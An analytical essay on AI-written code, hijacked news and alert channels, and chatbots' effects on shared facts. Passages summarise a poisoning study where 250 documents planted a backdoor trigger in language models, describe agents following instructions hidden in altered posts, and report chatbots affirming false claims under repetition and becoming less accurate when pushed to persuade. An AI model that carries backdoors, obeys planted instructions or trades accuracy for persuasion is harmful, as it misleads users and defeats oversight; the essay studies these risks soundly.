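*Critical software* is software whose failure or takeover would harm many people or the institutions they rely on. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still write most core logic and security-critical configuration, while AI concentrates on routine work. Their detector attributed to AI 9.7 per cent of configuration and data files, 22.3 per cent of tests and 34.5 per cent of core program files. The last figure is consistent with people writing most core files, but it isn't evidence that programmers keep AI away from important code. The detector's errors make all three figures doubtful.

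We also can't learn much from popular GitHub projects about the private software that runs banks, election offices and emergency warnings. The companies that write it rarely publish their code, so outsiders can't measure how much of it AI wrote. The UN panel's figure of 75 per cent covers only AI developers, so it doesn't measure this either.

Mao and colleagues found that changes involving AI were less common than human ones in the month before a release, which suggests that programmers avoid AI when a mistake would do the most harm. But AI code can endanger even the most sensitive program without being part of it. Office workers increasingly ask chatbots for small scripts to sort files or send emails, and Kahn and Hastings point out that these often run with the user's own permissions and no security review. A clerk's script may then have access to records that an official program protects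 carefully. AI code also had more high-risk alerts than human code in languages including C, which is common in operating systems and industrial equipment.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

People wrote most of the software that AI now examines and left many flaws in it, including the one that survived for 27 years in OpenBSD. In March 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. In April Mozilla announced that the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox's maintainers had a commercial partner in this work, but they had to confirm and fix the flaws, so the results don't depend only on Anthropic's claims.

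Smaller projects may struggle to do the same. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written by AI. A maintainer may spend hours disproving a false report that took almost no effort to send. AI therefore helps maintainers most when the people running it also check its results.

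Fixing a flaw is harder than finding it because the fix must not break anything else. Surikov had the Claude models correct their own first drafts, using advice from a second AI reviewer and the findings of two scanners.

| Model | First drafts with no findings (per cent) | Programs with no findings after repair (per cent) | Repairs that added a new kind of finding (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 69.6 | 18.1 |
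| Sonnet 4.6 | 46.9 | 75.4 | 15.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 34.8 | 65.4 | 21.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.6 | 67.3 | 17.7 |

All four models improved, and the weakest made the largest gain, but the scanners still flagged about 25 to 35 per cent of each model's programs. The advice came from the same scanners used to measure the results, so a model could have learned to avoid their warnings without making its programs as safe as the results suggest. The scores also don't show whether the repaired programs still worked as intended.

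Asking an AI tool for a security review can help even without scanners. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to improve participants' code using best security practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption. But it added a missing check of the server's identity in only 42 per cent of cases, and for the harder task it overlooked several serious omissions. Only two of the 44 professionals had deliberately raised security with Copilot, so tools that run such a review automatically would probably help more than advising programmers to ask for one.

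### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain

The ability to find security flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the AI model Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company's network.

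Defenders have some advantages. They can examine private code, test it before release and repair a flaw permanently, and AI companies can give them access to a powerful model before anyone else gets it. But defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. A repair also doesn't protect anyone until the software's owner installs it.

A simple calculation shows why installation matters. Suppose attackers would take ten years on average to find a certain flaw, defenders would take five, and each side's chance of finding it stays the same from day to day. Once defenders find it, owners take three months to install the repair. The table gives the chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair is installed.

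| Situation | Chance that attackers find the flaw in time (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 35 |
| AI makes both sides ten times faster | 48 |
| AI makes both sides ten times faster, and owners install repairs within a week | 35 |
| AI makes only defenders ten times faster | 7 |

When AI speeds up both sides equally, attackers gain, because three months is now long enough for them to find many flaws they would previously have missed. The real effect could be larger, because AI can also help attackers work out where a flaw was from its published repair. Defenders gain most if they get the best models first and use the head start to repair software.

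The amount of new code matters as well. If a project gains 30 flaws a month and its maintainers remove a tenth of all flaws each month, the total settles at 300. If AI triples the number of new flaws, the total rises to 900 unless maintainers also remove them three times as fast. A browser maker with a security team and automatic updates may manage that, but the town hall in Birch, whose server holds the results of the well tests, may have nobody responsible for installing updates.

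## When a security failure becomes a false public fact

If an intruder breaks into the server in Birch's town hall and only reads the files, learning whose wells contain arsenic, the town has lost *confidentiality*. If he shuts the server down, the town has lost *availability*, and residents can't look up their results until someone restores the server. If he changes a failed test to a pass, or sends a notice in the council's name that every well is safe, the town has lost *integrity*, the assurance that nobody has altered or forged its data or messages.

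A leak can hurt people badly without making anyone believe something false. A shutdown leaves people uninformed, but they know they are missing information. In November 2026, the news agency AFP took a platform offline after an intruder misused clients' login details. AFP's newsrooms kept working normally, according to Cybernews' *Hackers strike AFP taking global news platform offline*, so clients lost access to real stories but did not receive false ones.

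Loss of integrity affects shared truth most directly. A resident who hears a false rumour that the wells are safe would normally check the town hall's website. If an attacker has posted it there, checking makes her more confident of it, and everyone else who checks will make the same mistake.

### Hijacked channels

At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, attackers used the hijacked Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies media around the world, to announce falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. KQED cites an estimate that the fall in share prices that followed briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. AP and the White House quickly denied the story. By about 1:13, the Associated Press (2013) reported, shares were trading about where they had been before the tweet. The market had recovered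 well before Twitter suspended the account, which happened after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

An attacker took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, on 9 January 2024. At 4:11 pm the attacker falsely announced that the SEC had approved funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors had long awaited. The price of bitcoin jumped by more than $1,000, SecurityWeek reports. According to the SEC (2024), its chair denied the announcement from his own account at 4:26, and staff posted a correction on the hijacked account at 4:42.

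Both falsehoods were easy to disprove. Reporters could ask the White House whether the president was hurt, and the SEC always publishes its decisions on its website before mentioning them on social media.

Qatar had more trouble correcting a forgery in 2017. At 00:13 on 24 May, a report on the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency quoted inflammatory remarks that the emir had supposedly made at a military ceremony. He had made no such speech, and Al-Bab's *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'* (2017) cites numerous witnesses who say so. Qatar's Government Communications Office says it alerted all regional broadcasters within 45 minutes. But some media kept reporting the remarks, and Dawn describes an article on Al-Arabiya's English website that claimed to prove there had been no hack. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other countries cut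 ties with Qatar, partly because of the remarks, according to Reuters' *Qatar investigation finds state news agency hacked* (2017).

The forgery may not have deceived those governments. According to the Daily Mirror (2017), the Washington Post reported that the UAE had arranged the hack to create a pretext, which the UAE denied. If the Post was right, the dispute would probably have happened anyway, and the false quotes mainly helped to justify it to the public. Qatar denied the quotes, but people who already distrusted Qatar had little reason to believe its denial, and the region, like Birch, had no source that both sides trusted.

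The Ghostwriter campaign worked more slowly. Foster, Riddell and colleagues (2020), in *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign*, linked a series of operations that had spread anti-NATO stories in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland since at least March 2017. In some of them, attackers broke into the publishing systems of real news sites. LRT's *Russia-aligned hackers conducted anti-NATO fake news campaign in Lithuania* (2020) reports that the attackers replaced the sites' content with invented articles, and names a local news site in Kaunas as one target. The attackers then used forged emails and social media to send people to the articles. One false story, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Fake Stories in Real News Sites* (2020), was that NATO soldiers were spreading the coronavirus. The effect of such stories is much harder to measure than that of the AP tweet, because no market price reflects how many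 people believed them.

### False alarms in Ukraine

Forged emergency warnings are especially dangerous because people have little time to check them. At about 10:50 pm on 1 November 2026, an app that Ukrainians use for air raid alerts began sending false warnings of radiation, chemical attack and street fighting. The air force said on Telegram that there was no radiation threat, and the false alerts cleared after about an hour, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's air raid alert system hacked, Air Force says*. Officials said the street sirens and a separate Kyiv city app were working as usual, although the newspaper's journalists reported alerts sounding in the streets. President Zelensky blamed Russia. Russia's emergency ministry said hackers had sent false alerts through its app too, according to ETV Bharat's *Ukraine And Russia Report Fake Emergency Alerts After Cyberattack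 Targets Apps* (2026).

Three days later, attackers gained control of the Kyiv Independent's website and one of its newsletter services. At about 1 am they emailed readers that Zelensky had launched a nuclear warhead at Kyiv. The editor emailed a correction about two hours later, according to Gândul's *Utilizatorii din România, afectați de atacul cibernetic asupra publicației ucrainene "Kyiv Independent"*. The Kyiv Independent later explained that the attackers sent three more emails that afternoon, some of which falsely reported a physical attack on Zelensky. Within a day, readers had received both false reports and a correction from the same newspaper. The attackers also put false posts on the website, which staff deleted immediately.

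Few people seem to have believed these claims. Ukrainians responded to the false alerts with jokes and memes, according to TSN's *Ядерная боеголовка на Киев*, and the emails advertised the attackers' Telegram channel. A more careful attacker would have chosen a plausible claim. On 6 November, someone used the newsletter of another outlet, Ukrainska Pravda, to report an invented terrorist attack in Kyiv.

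Even forgeries that nobody believes can make people doubt genuine announcements. Suppose an emergency happens on one day in 1,000, an app always warns of it, and attackers forge a warning on one day in 100,000. Then about 99 per cent of warnings are genuine. If forgeries become as common as emergencies, only half the warnings are genuine, and a reasonable person may hesitate before running to a shelter.

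There is a hint of this in Ukraine. UA.News' *The Air Raid Alert app has partially resumed operations following a cyberattack* includes instructions for people who uninstalled the app because of the attack and want it back. Those people would have missed real alerts from the app in the meantime. But some may have uninstalled it out of worry about their phones rather than doubt about the warnings, since rumours were circulating that the hackers had broken into users' devices. A count of how many people stopped using the app, and for how long, would be better evidence.

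### Did AI-written code let the attackers in?

AI-written code did not cause the older cases. The attacks on AP and the Qatar News Agency and the Ghostwriter operations that Foster and colleagues described all happened years before AI coding tools came into common use. Before the AP hack, someone had sent phishing messages to the agency's staff, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The attacker in the SEC case got a phone company to transfer the number linked to the agency's X account, then used it to reset the password.

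The origin of the flaws is less clear in the recent Ukrainian cases. The Kyiv Independent said that it had fixed vulnerabilities, but not who or what had written the faulty code. Attackers defaced the website of the state news agency Ukrinform on 11 November. Its director said that attackers were increasingly using AI, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Hackers target Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, replace website with anti-Ukrainian messages*, but that claim is about the attackers' tools, not where the flaws came from.

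The closest case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its founder said AI had built it and he had not written a single line of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding a database key in the code that the website sent to every visitor. Such a key is safe to publish if the database limits what its holder can read or change, but Moltbook's database did not. Anyone with the key could read private messages, take over any agent's account and rewrite any post.

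Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. By 00:13 Moltbook had stopped outsiders from reading the agents' passwords and private messages. But at 00:31 the researchers found they could still edit posts, and they changed one to prove it. Moltbook blocked editing 13 minutes later. So a site can protect its private data and still let strangers alter what it publishes. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that his team had found the same kind of exposure in many other AI-built applications.

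The public was also misled about Moltbook, where agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. Many people thought this behaviour had emerged without human direction. Li (2026) tested that idea in *The Moltbook Illusion* using the times of posts. The agents' software woke them at regular intervals, so Li treated irregular posting as a sign that a person was intervening. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and 15.3 per cent autonomous. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

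Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human control, and it did not match other possible signs, such as promotional language. Li's main evidence for it comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which a person had to log every agent back in. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

People did not need the security flaw to create these stories, because they could tell their own agents what to post. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the exposed data before Moltbook secured it. Moltbook's AI-written code had a serious flaw, and a misleading story spread around the world, but nothing shows that the flaw produced the story.

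Other reported security failures also did not create a false public fact. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* describes an education app, built with an AI tool, that let anyone change users' credit balances or send bulk emails without logging in. A researcher found the flaw, and the article does not report that anyone used it to send a false announcement. iAfrica's *AI-Built Website Hacked Six Days After Launch* describes a South African business whose AI-built site exposed the administrator's password. Attackers took the site down, though the story comes from the head of a hosting company that offers a competing website builder.

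### False pages and poisoned training data

A hijacked news site can now mislead people who never visit it, because chatbots search the web and repeat what they find. Attackers can also publish false pages of their own, without breaking into a site, and hope that chatbots will use them.

The best-known dispute about this concerns the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their replies. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues challenged that finding later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found false claims in only about 5 per cent of replies and references to the network in about 8 per cent.

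The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. NewsGuard tested only false claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article supporting it. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mostly on subjects that few reliable sources had covered. If they are right, publishing accurate information on those subjects could protect chatbot users as effectively as blocking the false sites.

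Attackers could also tamper with the text a model learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) summarises an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents gave a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model had learned from over 20 times as much text. Researchers had commonly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, in which case an attack that took 250 documents for the smaller model would have taken more than 5,000 for the larger one.

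This makes poisoning look more practical, but the backdoor in the experiment only made the model produce gibberish when given the trigger (InfoQ, 2025). It did not teach the model a false fact, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the behaviours as low-stakes. Many accurate documents in the training data would contradict a false claim that boiling removes arsenic, whereas none contradict an invented trigger, so it might take far more than 250 pages to change what a chatbot tells everyone. The number could be smaller for an obscure subject that hardly anyone has written about.

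Tampering may matter more as people let AI agents act for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that future manipulation could target these agents as well as people. An altered post can contain both false information and instructions, and an agent that follows the instructions could mislead its owner or pass the falsehood to other agents.

### How well the argument holds up

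The argument that insecure AI-written code will damage shared truth depends on four claims:

1. *AI leaves flaws in software that stores or announces public facts.* Moltbook and the education app show that AI-built websites can have such flaws. How far AI-written code has reached critical software is still unknown.
2. *Attackers use these flaws to forge or alter information that they could not otherwise have changed.* This is the least supported claim. None of the cases above shows it happening, and the SEC's attacker succeeded by taking over a phone number, which better code at the SEC would not have prevented.
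3. *People believe the false information, or stop believing the genuine source.* The market reactions in 2013 and 2024 show that people can act on a forgery within minutes. Evidence of lasting belief or distrust is much thinner.
4. *Corrections arrive too late or fail to persuade people.* The AP and SEC corrections worked quickly. Qatar's failed with part of its audience, but political hostility probably explains that better than any property of the software.

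The known cases may make the problem look smaller than it is, because nearly all of them are forged announcements, which somebody notices as soon as they appear. An intruder who changed a few well test results in Birch might never be noticed. The shortage of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence that altered records are rare than that false announcements are rare.

### Protections

Independent channels have the best record. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the false AP tweet never appeared on the agency's news wire. Editors who looked there therefore had a reason to doubt it. In the example where half of an app's warnings are forged, suppose the town also has sirens, which attackers set off falsely on one day in 1,000. If the two kinds of forgery are unrelated, they will coincide on only one day in a million. A warning given by both the app and the sirens is then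 genuine about 99.9 per cent of the time.

The calculation fails if one attacker can control both channels. The forged quotes in Qatar appeared on the news agency's website and its Twitter feed, and attackers reached both the Kyiv Independent's website and its newsletter. Two channels run by one organisation may offer little more protection than one. An outlet with separate owners, staff and passwords offers more protection if the public trusts it.

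Backups help after an organisation notices a change. If Birch's clerk overwrites last month's copy with the altered results, the true ones are gone, so the town needs to keep older copies that an intruder cannot reach through the server. A paper certificate for each well's owner would also be a backup, and residents could compare it with the official record themselves.

A digital signature can reveal an unnoticed change. The laboratory that tests the wells uses a secret key to compute a code from each result, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the laboratory signed exactly that text. If an intruder at the town hall changes a single digit, the check fails. But the signature does not protect the results if the intruder can use the secret key. Portal Obronny's *Uśmiercili Zełenskiego. Hakerzy przejęli systemy The Kyiv Independent* reports that the false Kyiv Independent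 emails passed the standard checks of an email's origin because the attackers sent them through the newspaper's own authorised system.

Some basic precautions take little effort. X switched off the second login check on the SEC's account in July 2023, after staff who were having trouble logging in asked it to, and the check was still off when the account was attacked six months later. The check might have stopped the attacker, unless it relied on a text message to the stolen phone number. An alert system could require two people to approve a nuclear warning from separate devices, though this would delay a real warning.

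A provenance label is a signed record that a camera or editing program attaches to a photograph, video or other media file, showing where the file came from and how people have changed it. This can help a newspaper show that a picture is genuine, but a missing label proves little, because many genuine files have never had one and some websites remove labels when users upload files. Labels would also not have exposed the false AP tweet unless readers had learned to expect one on every AP post. And a label is evidence only of where information came from, not of whether it is accurate. Alder's town hall could sign and label every water test correctly, and the results would still be wrong, because its kit cannot detect arsenic.

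## Evidence that AI can bring people closer to the facts

Alder's residents trust a test kit that cannot detect arsenic. A chatbot could tell them that it can't, and would give the same explanation to anyone who asked how the kit works. Several writers expect AI to affect public knowledge mostly in this way, and some randomised trials support their view.

### The case for convergence

The philosopher Dan Williams set out the best-known version of the argument in a March 2026 essay, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that large language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century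 ago, which would gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens. A chatbot can also explain the same point twenty times, which few human experts have the patience to do.

Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes media that push people toward different views of reality from media that push them toward a shared one. A social media feed selects different material for each user, whereas a chatbot that knows nothing about its user behaves in much the same way for everyone. Rival companies also train their models on similar text. Matthews' example is the fatal shooting of Renee Good by an immigration agent in Minneapolis in January 2026. When users of X asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, whether she had tried to run the agent over, it answered that she had not. Many conservatives on X disliked the answer, but Matthews got similar ones from three rival models.

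Eric Levitz adds in Vox that companies have a commercial reason to make their models accurate.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. In trials with 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot increased political knowledge about as much as searching the web. The benefit therefore depends on what people would otherwise have done. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin makes this point about chatbot research in general. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people's decisions is also consistent with the claim that AI can bring people closer to the facts.

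But people can also converge on an error, as Alder's residents did. Matthews compares chatbots to American television news in the 1960s, when three networks gave most viewers a similar picture of the world. That picture was also narrow. In 1961 the head of CBS fired a correspondent for speaking in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation. Williams concedes that experts can be wrong and that chatbots could reduce diversity of opinion. Matthews worries more about sycophancy, which gives each user a different answer. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) questions whether the effect will be large in either direction, because most people will probably keep following little political news.

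### Debunking conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can correct a firmly held false belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell.

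A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The trial therefore tested the effect of a model that argues for the truth and gets nearly all its facts right.

The psychologist Robbie Sutton objected in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed. A fall of 20 per cent, for example, would take someone from 80 points to 64, which still leans towards belief in the conspiracy theory. Sutton also thinks that the psychological needs behind such beliefs remained.

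*Science*, which published the trial, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Costello and his co-authors had found that they had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September they released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and they still report an effect of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

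Later experiments looked for the cause of this effect. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment with 955 people in which the effect also persisted when researchers presented the AI as a human expert. This suggests that the arguments matter more than any trust in machines.

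Old conspiracy theories are easy to debunk because people have collected evidence against them for decades. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments on newer ones, held soon after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants talked to a debunking chatbot, read a sheet of 15 sourced facts or had an unrelated conversation. The debunking chatbot was instructed to admit when nobody yet knew the answer. The researchers concluded that a chatbot can counter conspiracy theories while they are still forming.

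All these chatbots had instructions to debunk, and the participants had agreed to talk to them. Outside a study, a believer might never raise the subject, or might ask for evidence in favour of the theory. An ordinary chatbot may also start agreeing with a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which users repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of their responses, so some would be much more reliable debunkers than others.

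### Statements that a divided group can accept

Correcting individuals does not tell them what their neighbours believe. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this gap in a 2024 study in *Science*. In small groups, each member wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted which one the members would like best. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

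The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views often moved closer together after the discussion. The best statements included the minority's objections while keeping to the majority's position. In Birch, a statement like this could show each camp that the other also wants clean water. But the procedure rewards statements that people endorse and does not check their facts, so it could not establish whether the water is clean.

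Critics also doubt that such agreement is as valuable as agreement people reach by arguing. Janet Connor of Leiden University studied Polis, a platform that looks for consensus in people's opinions and has experimented with language models. She argues that its developers treat consensus as a pattern for a computer to find and so produce "illusions of consensus". *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues against automating parts of democratic decision-making. Both objections are weaker if the group can still reject or rewrite the machine's draft, as Tessler's participants partly could.

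### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many users of X now settle arguments by asking Grok whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 per cent). The low agreement among fact-checkers shows how hard many of these posts were to judge.

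The same research found that people who asked Grok were more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. This does little harm if the two chatbots agree, but if they diverge, each party could come to rely on a different account of the facts.

Breaking news is harder, because a model's training ended before the event and the first reports often contradict each other. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok described a genuine video of a bystander disarming a gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported in October 2025 that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of four AI assistants' answers about the news. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. These assistants have since changed,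 but even a faster or larger model cannot report facts that nobody has established yet.

X's Community Notes give AI a more limited role. Contributors propose notes that add context to a post, and X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. AI programs can now write notes too, and since February 2026 Grok has drafted notes that contributors help refine (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

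*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test of one AI writer of notes on X. Of its notes, 13.1 per cent reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0 per cent of human notes. But raters found only about 1 per cent of the AI's notes unhelpful, compared with 4 per cent of the human ones. The AI posted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which counts against a note in X's formula. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with 86 per cent growth in the notes that X shows widely. Most of their successful notes were on posts where no person had proposed one.

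This arrangement is closer to a shared way of checking facts than asking Grok is. A resident of Birch who distrusts the machine can still see that people from both camps examined the note and accepted it. But the process is slow. In the field test, even the successful human notes took a median of nearly six hours to be accepted, and a rumour can do most of its damage in that time.

### Does it work only when the model is right?

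*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which shares authors with the debunking trial, tested models instructed to argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. On average, the models changed belief about as much in either direction, which is a reason to worry about who controls them.

Truth did have some advantages. Debunking caused very large changes of mind more often than promotion did, and the false beliefs were reversible. When the researchers told a model to argue for the conspiracy using only accurate claims, it became much less persuasive. Debunking also changed what people were willing to post online about three times as much as promotion did, even when the models complied with instructions to do either. One recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracies, though the company that trained it could remove that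 protection.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers used another model, whose ratings closely matched those of human fact-checkers, to check 466,769 claims the models had made, and found that 81 per cent were accurate.

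The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It moved people's opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 points when the model was only told to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use facts. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time with this instruction and 78 per cent with other instructions.

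The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Picking replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. El and Zou found a similar trade-off in one of their two models when they trained it to please an audience.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
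|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points out of 100) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims (per cent) | 16.0 | 29.7 |

By these figures, someone in the most persuasive conditions would hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition. The errors themselves do not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. Developers might therefore be able to make a persuasive model more accurate without making it less persuasive.

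In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI could be more persuasive than human experts. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking with AI raised it by 21 pence.

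Much of the AI's advantage came from its speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Such an audience cannot keep a persuader accurate, so the people who build and instruct the model are responsible for doing so.

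However, the effect of one conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The issues were policy questions, so a change of opinion was not in itself a mistake. Nobody has measured the effect of hearing the same slant from the same chatbot every week for years.

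### Shared truth or one shared source?

Suppose everyone in Birch starts asking the same chatbot about the water. It correctly tells them that the wells contain arsenic. They believe it, know their neighbours believe it too, and vote to buy a filter. The chatbot's owner then alters it overnight, and in the morning it tells everyone the arsenic is gone.

If the residents all change their minds and switch off the filter, their agreement depended on what the chatbot said, not on what was in the water. They had accepted a true fact and it had become common knowledge, but they had no way to check it, because asking the same chatbot again is not a check. If ten households had also sent samples to a laboratory, the town would have noticed the contradiction and could have asked what had changed. The town would have had a shared truth only with the laboratory results, even though the chatbot's first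 answer was the same in both cases.

Nobody can personally check most of what they know, so dependence on AI is not in itself an objection to it. Encyclopedias and news agencies raise the same problem. Few readers of an Associated Press report can visit the scene, and a false tweet from the agency's account moved the stock market within minutes. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group large models with writing, print and internet search, which also let people use information that others have gathered.

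The reply is right about dependence, but a chatbot's answers are harder to inspect. A printed encyclopedia gives every reader the same text, and old copies survive a new edition. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every change. Thousands of news editors see the same news agency report, and some will know enough to question it. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user in private, so its owner can change what it tells people without leaving an earlier version for them to compare. The owner could also change the answers for only one region or group of users.

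Chatbots have advantages over an encyclopedia too. A user can ask for the sources behind an answer and read them, or put the question to a rival model. Asking a second model helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each gets 10 per cent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent. Both could be wrong on the full 10 per cent if they learned the same mistakes from the same text. Matthews welcomes the similarity between models because it brings people together, but it also makes a second opinion less valuable. Another danger, described in the lock-in model, is that a chatbot may learn its users' beliefs and return them as if they were independent evidence.

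### Owners who change the answers

The clearest public record of an owner altering a chatbot's political answers concerns Grok. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company, xAI, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts.

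Other changes were deliberate. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates instead. The New York Times put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported that updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. Also in July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok went on to praise Hitler, and the company apologised.

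Governments can also influence chatbots' answers. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from a fluent answer that leaves out the same facts.

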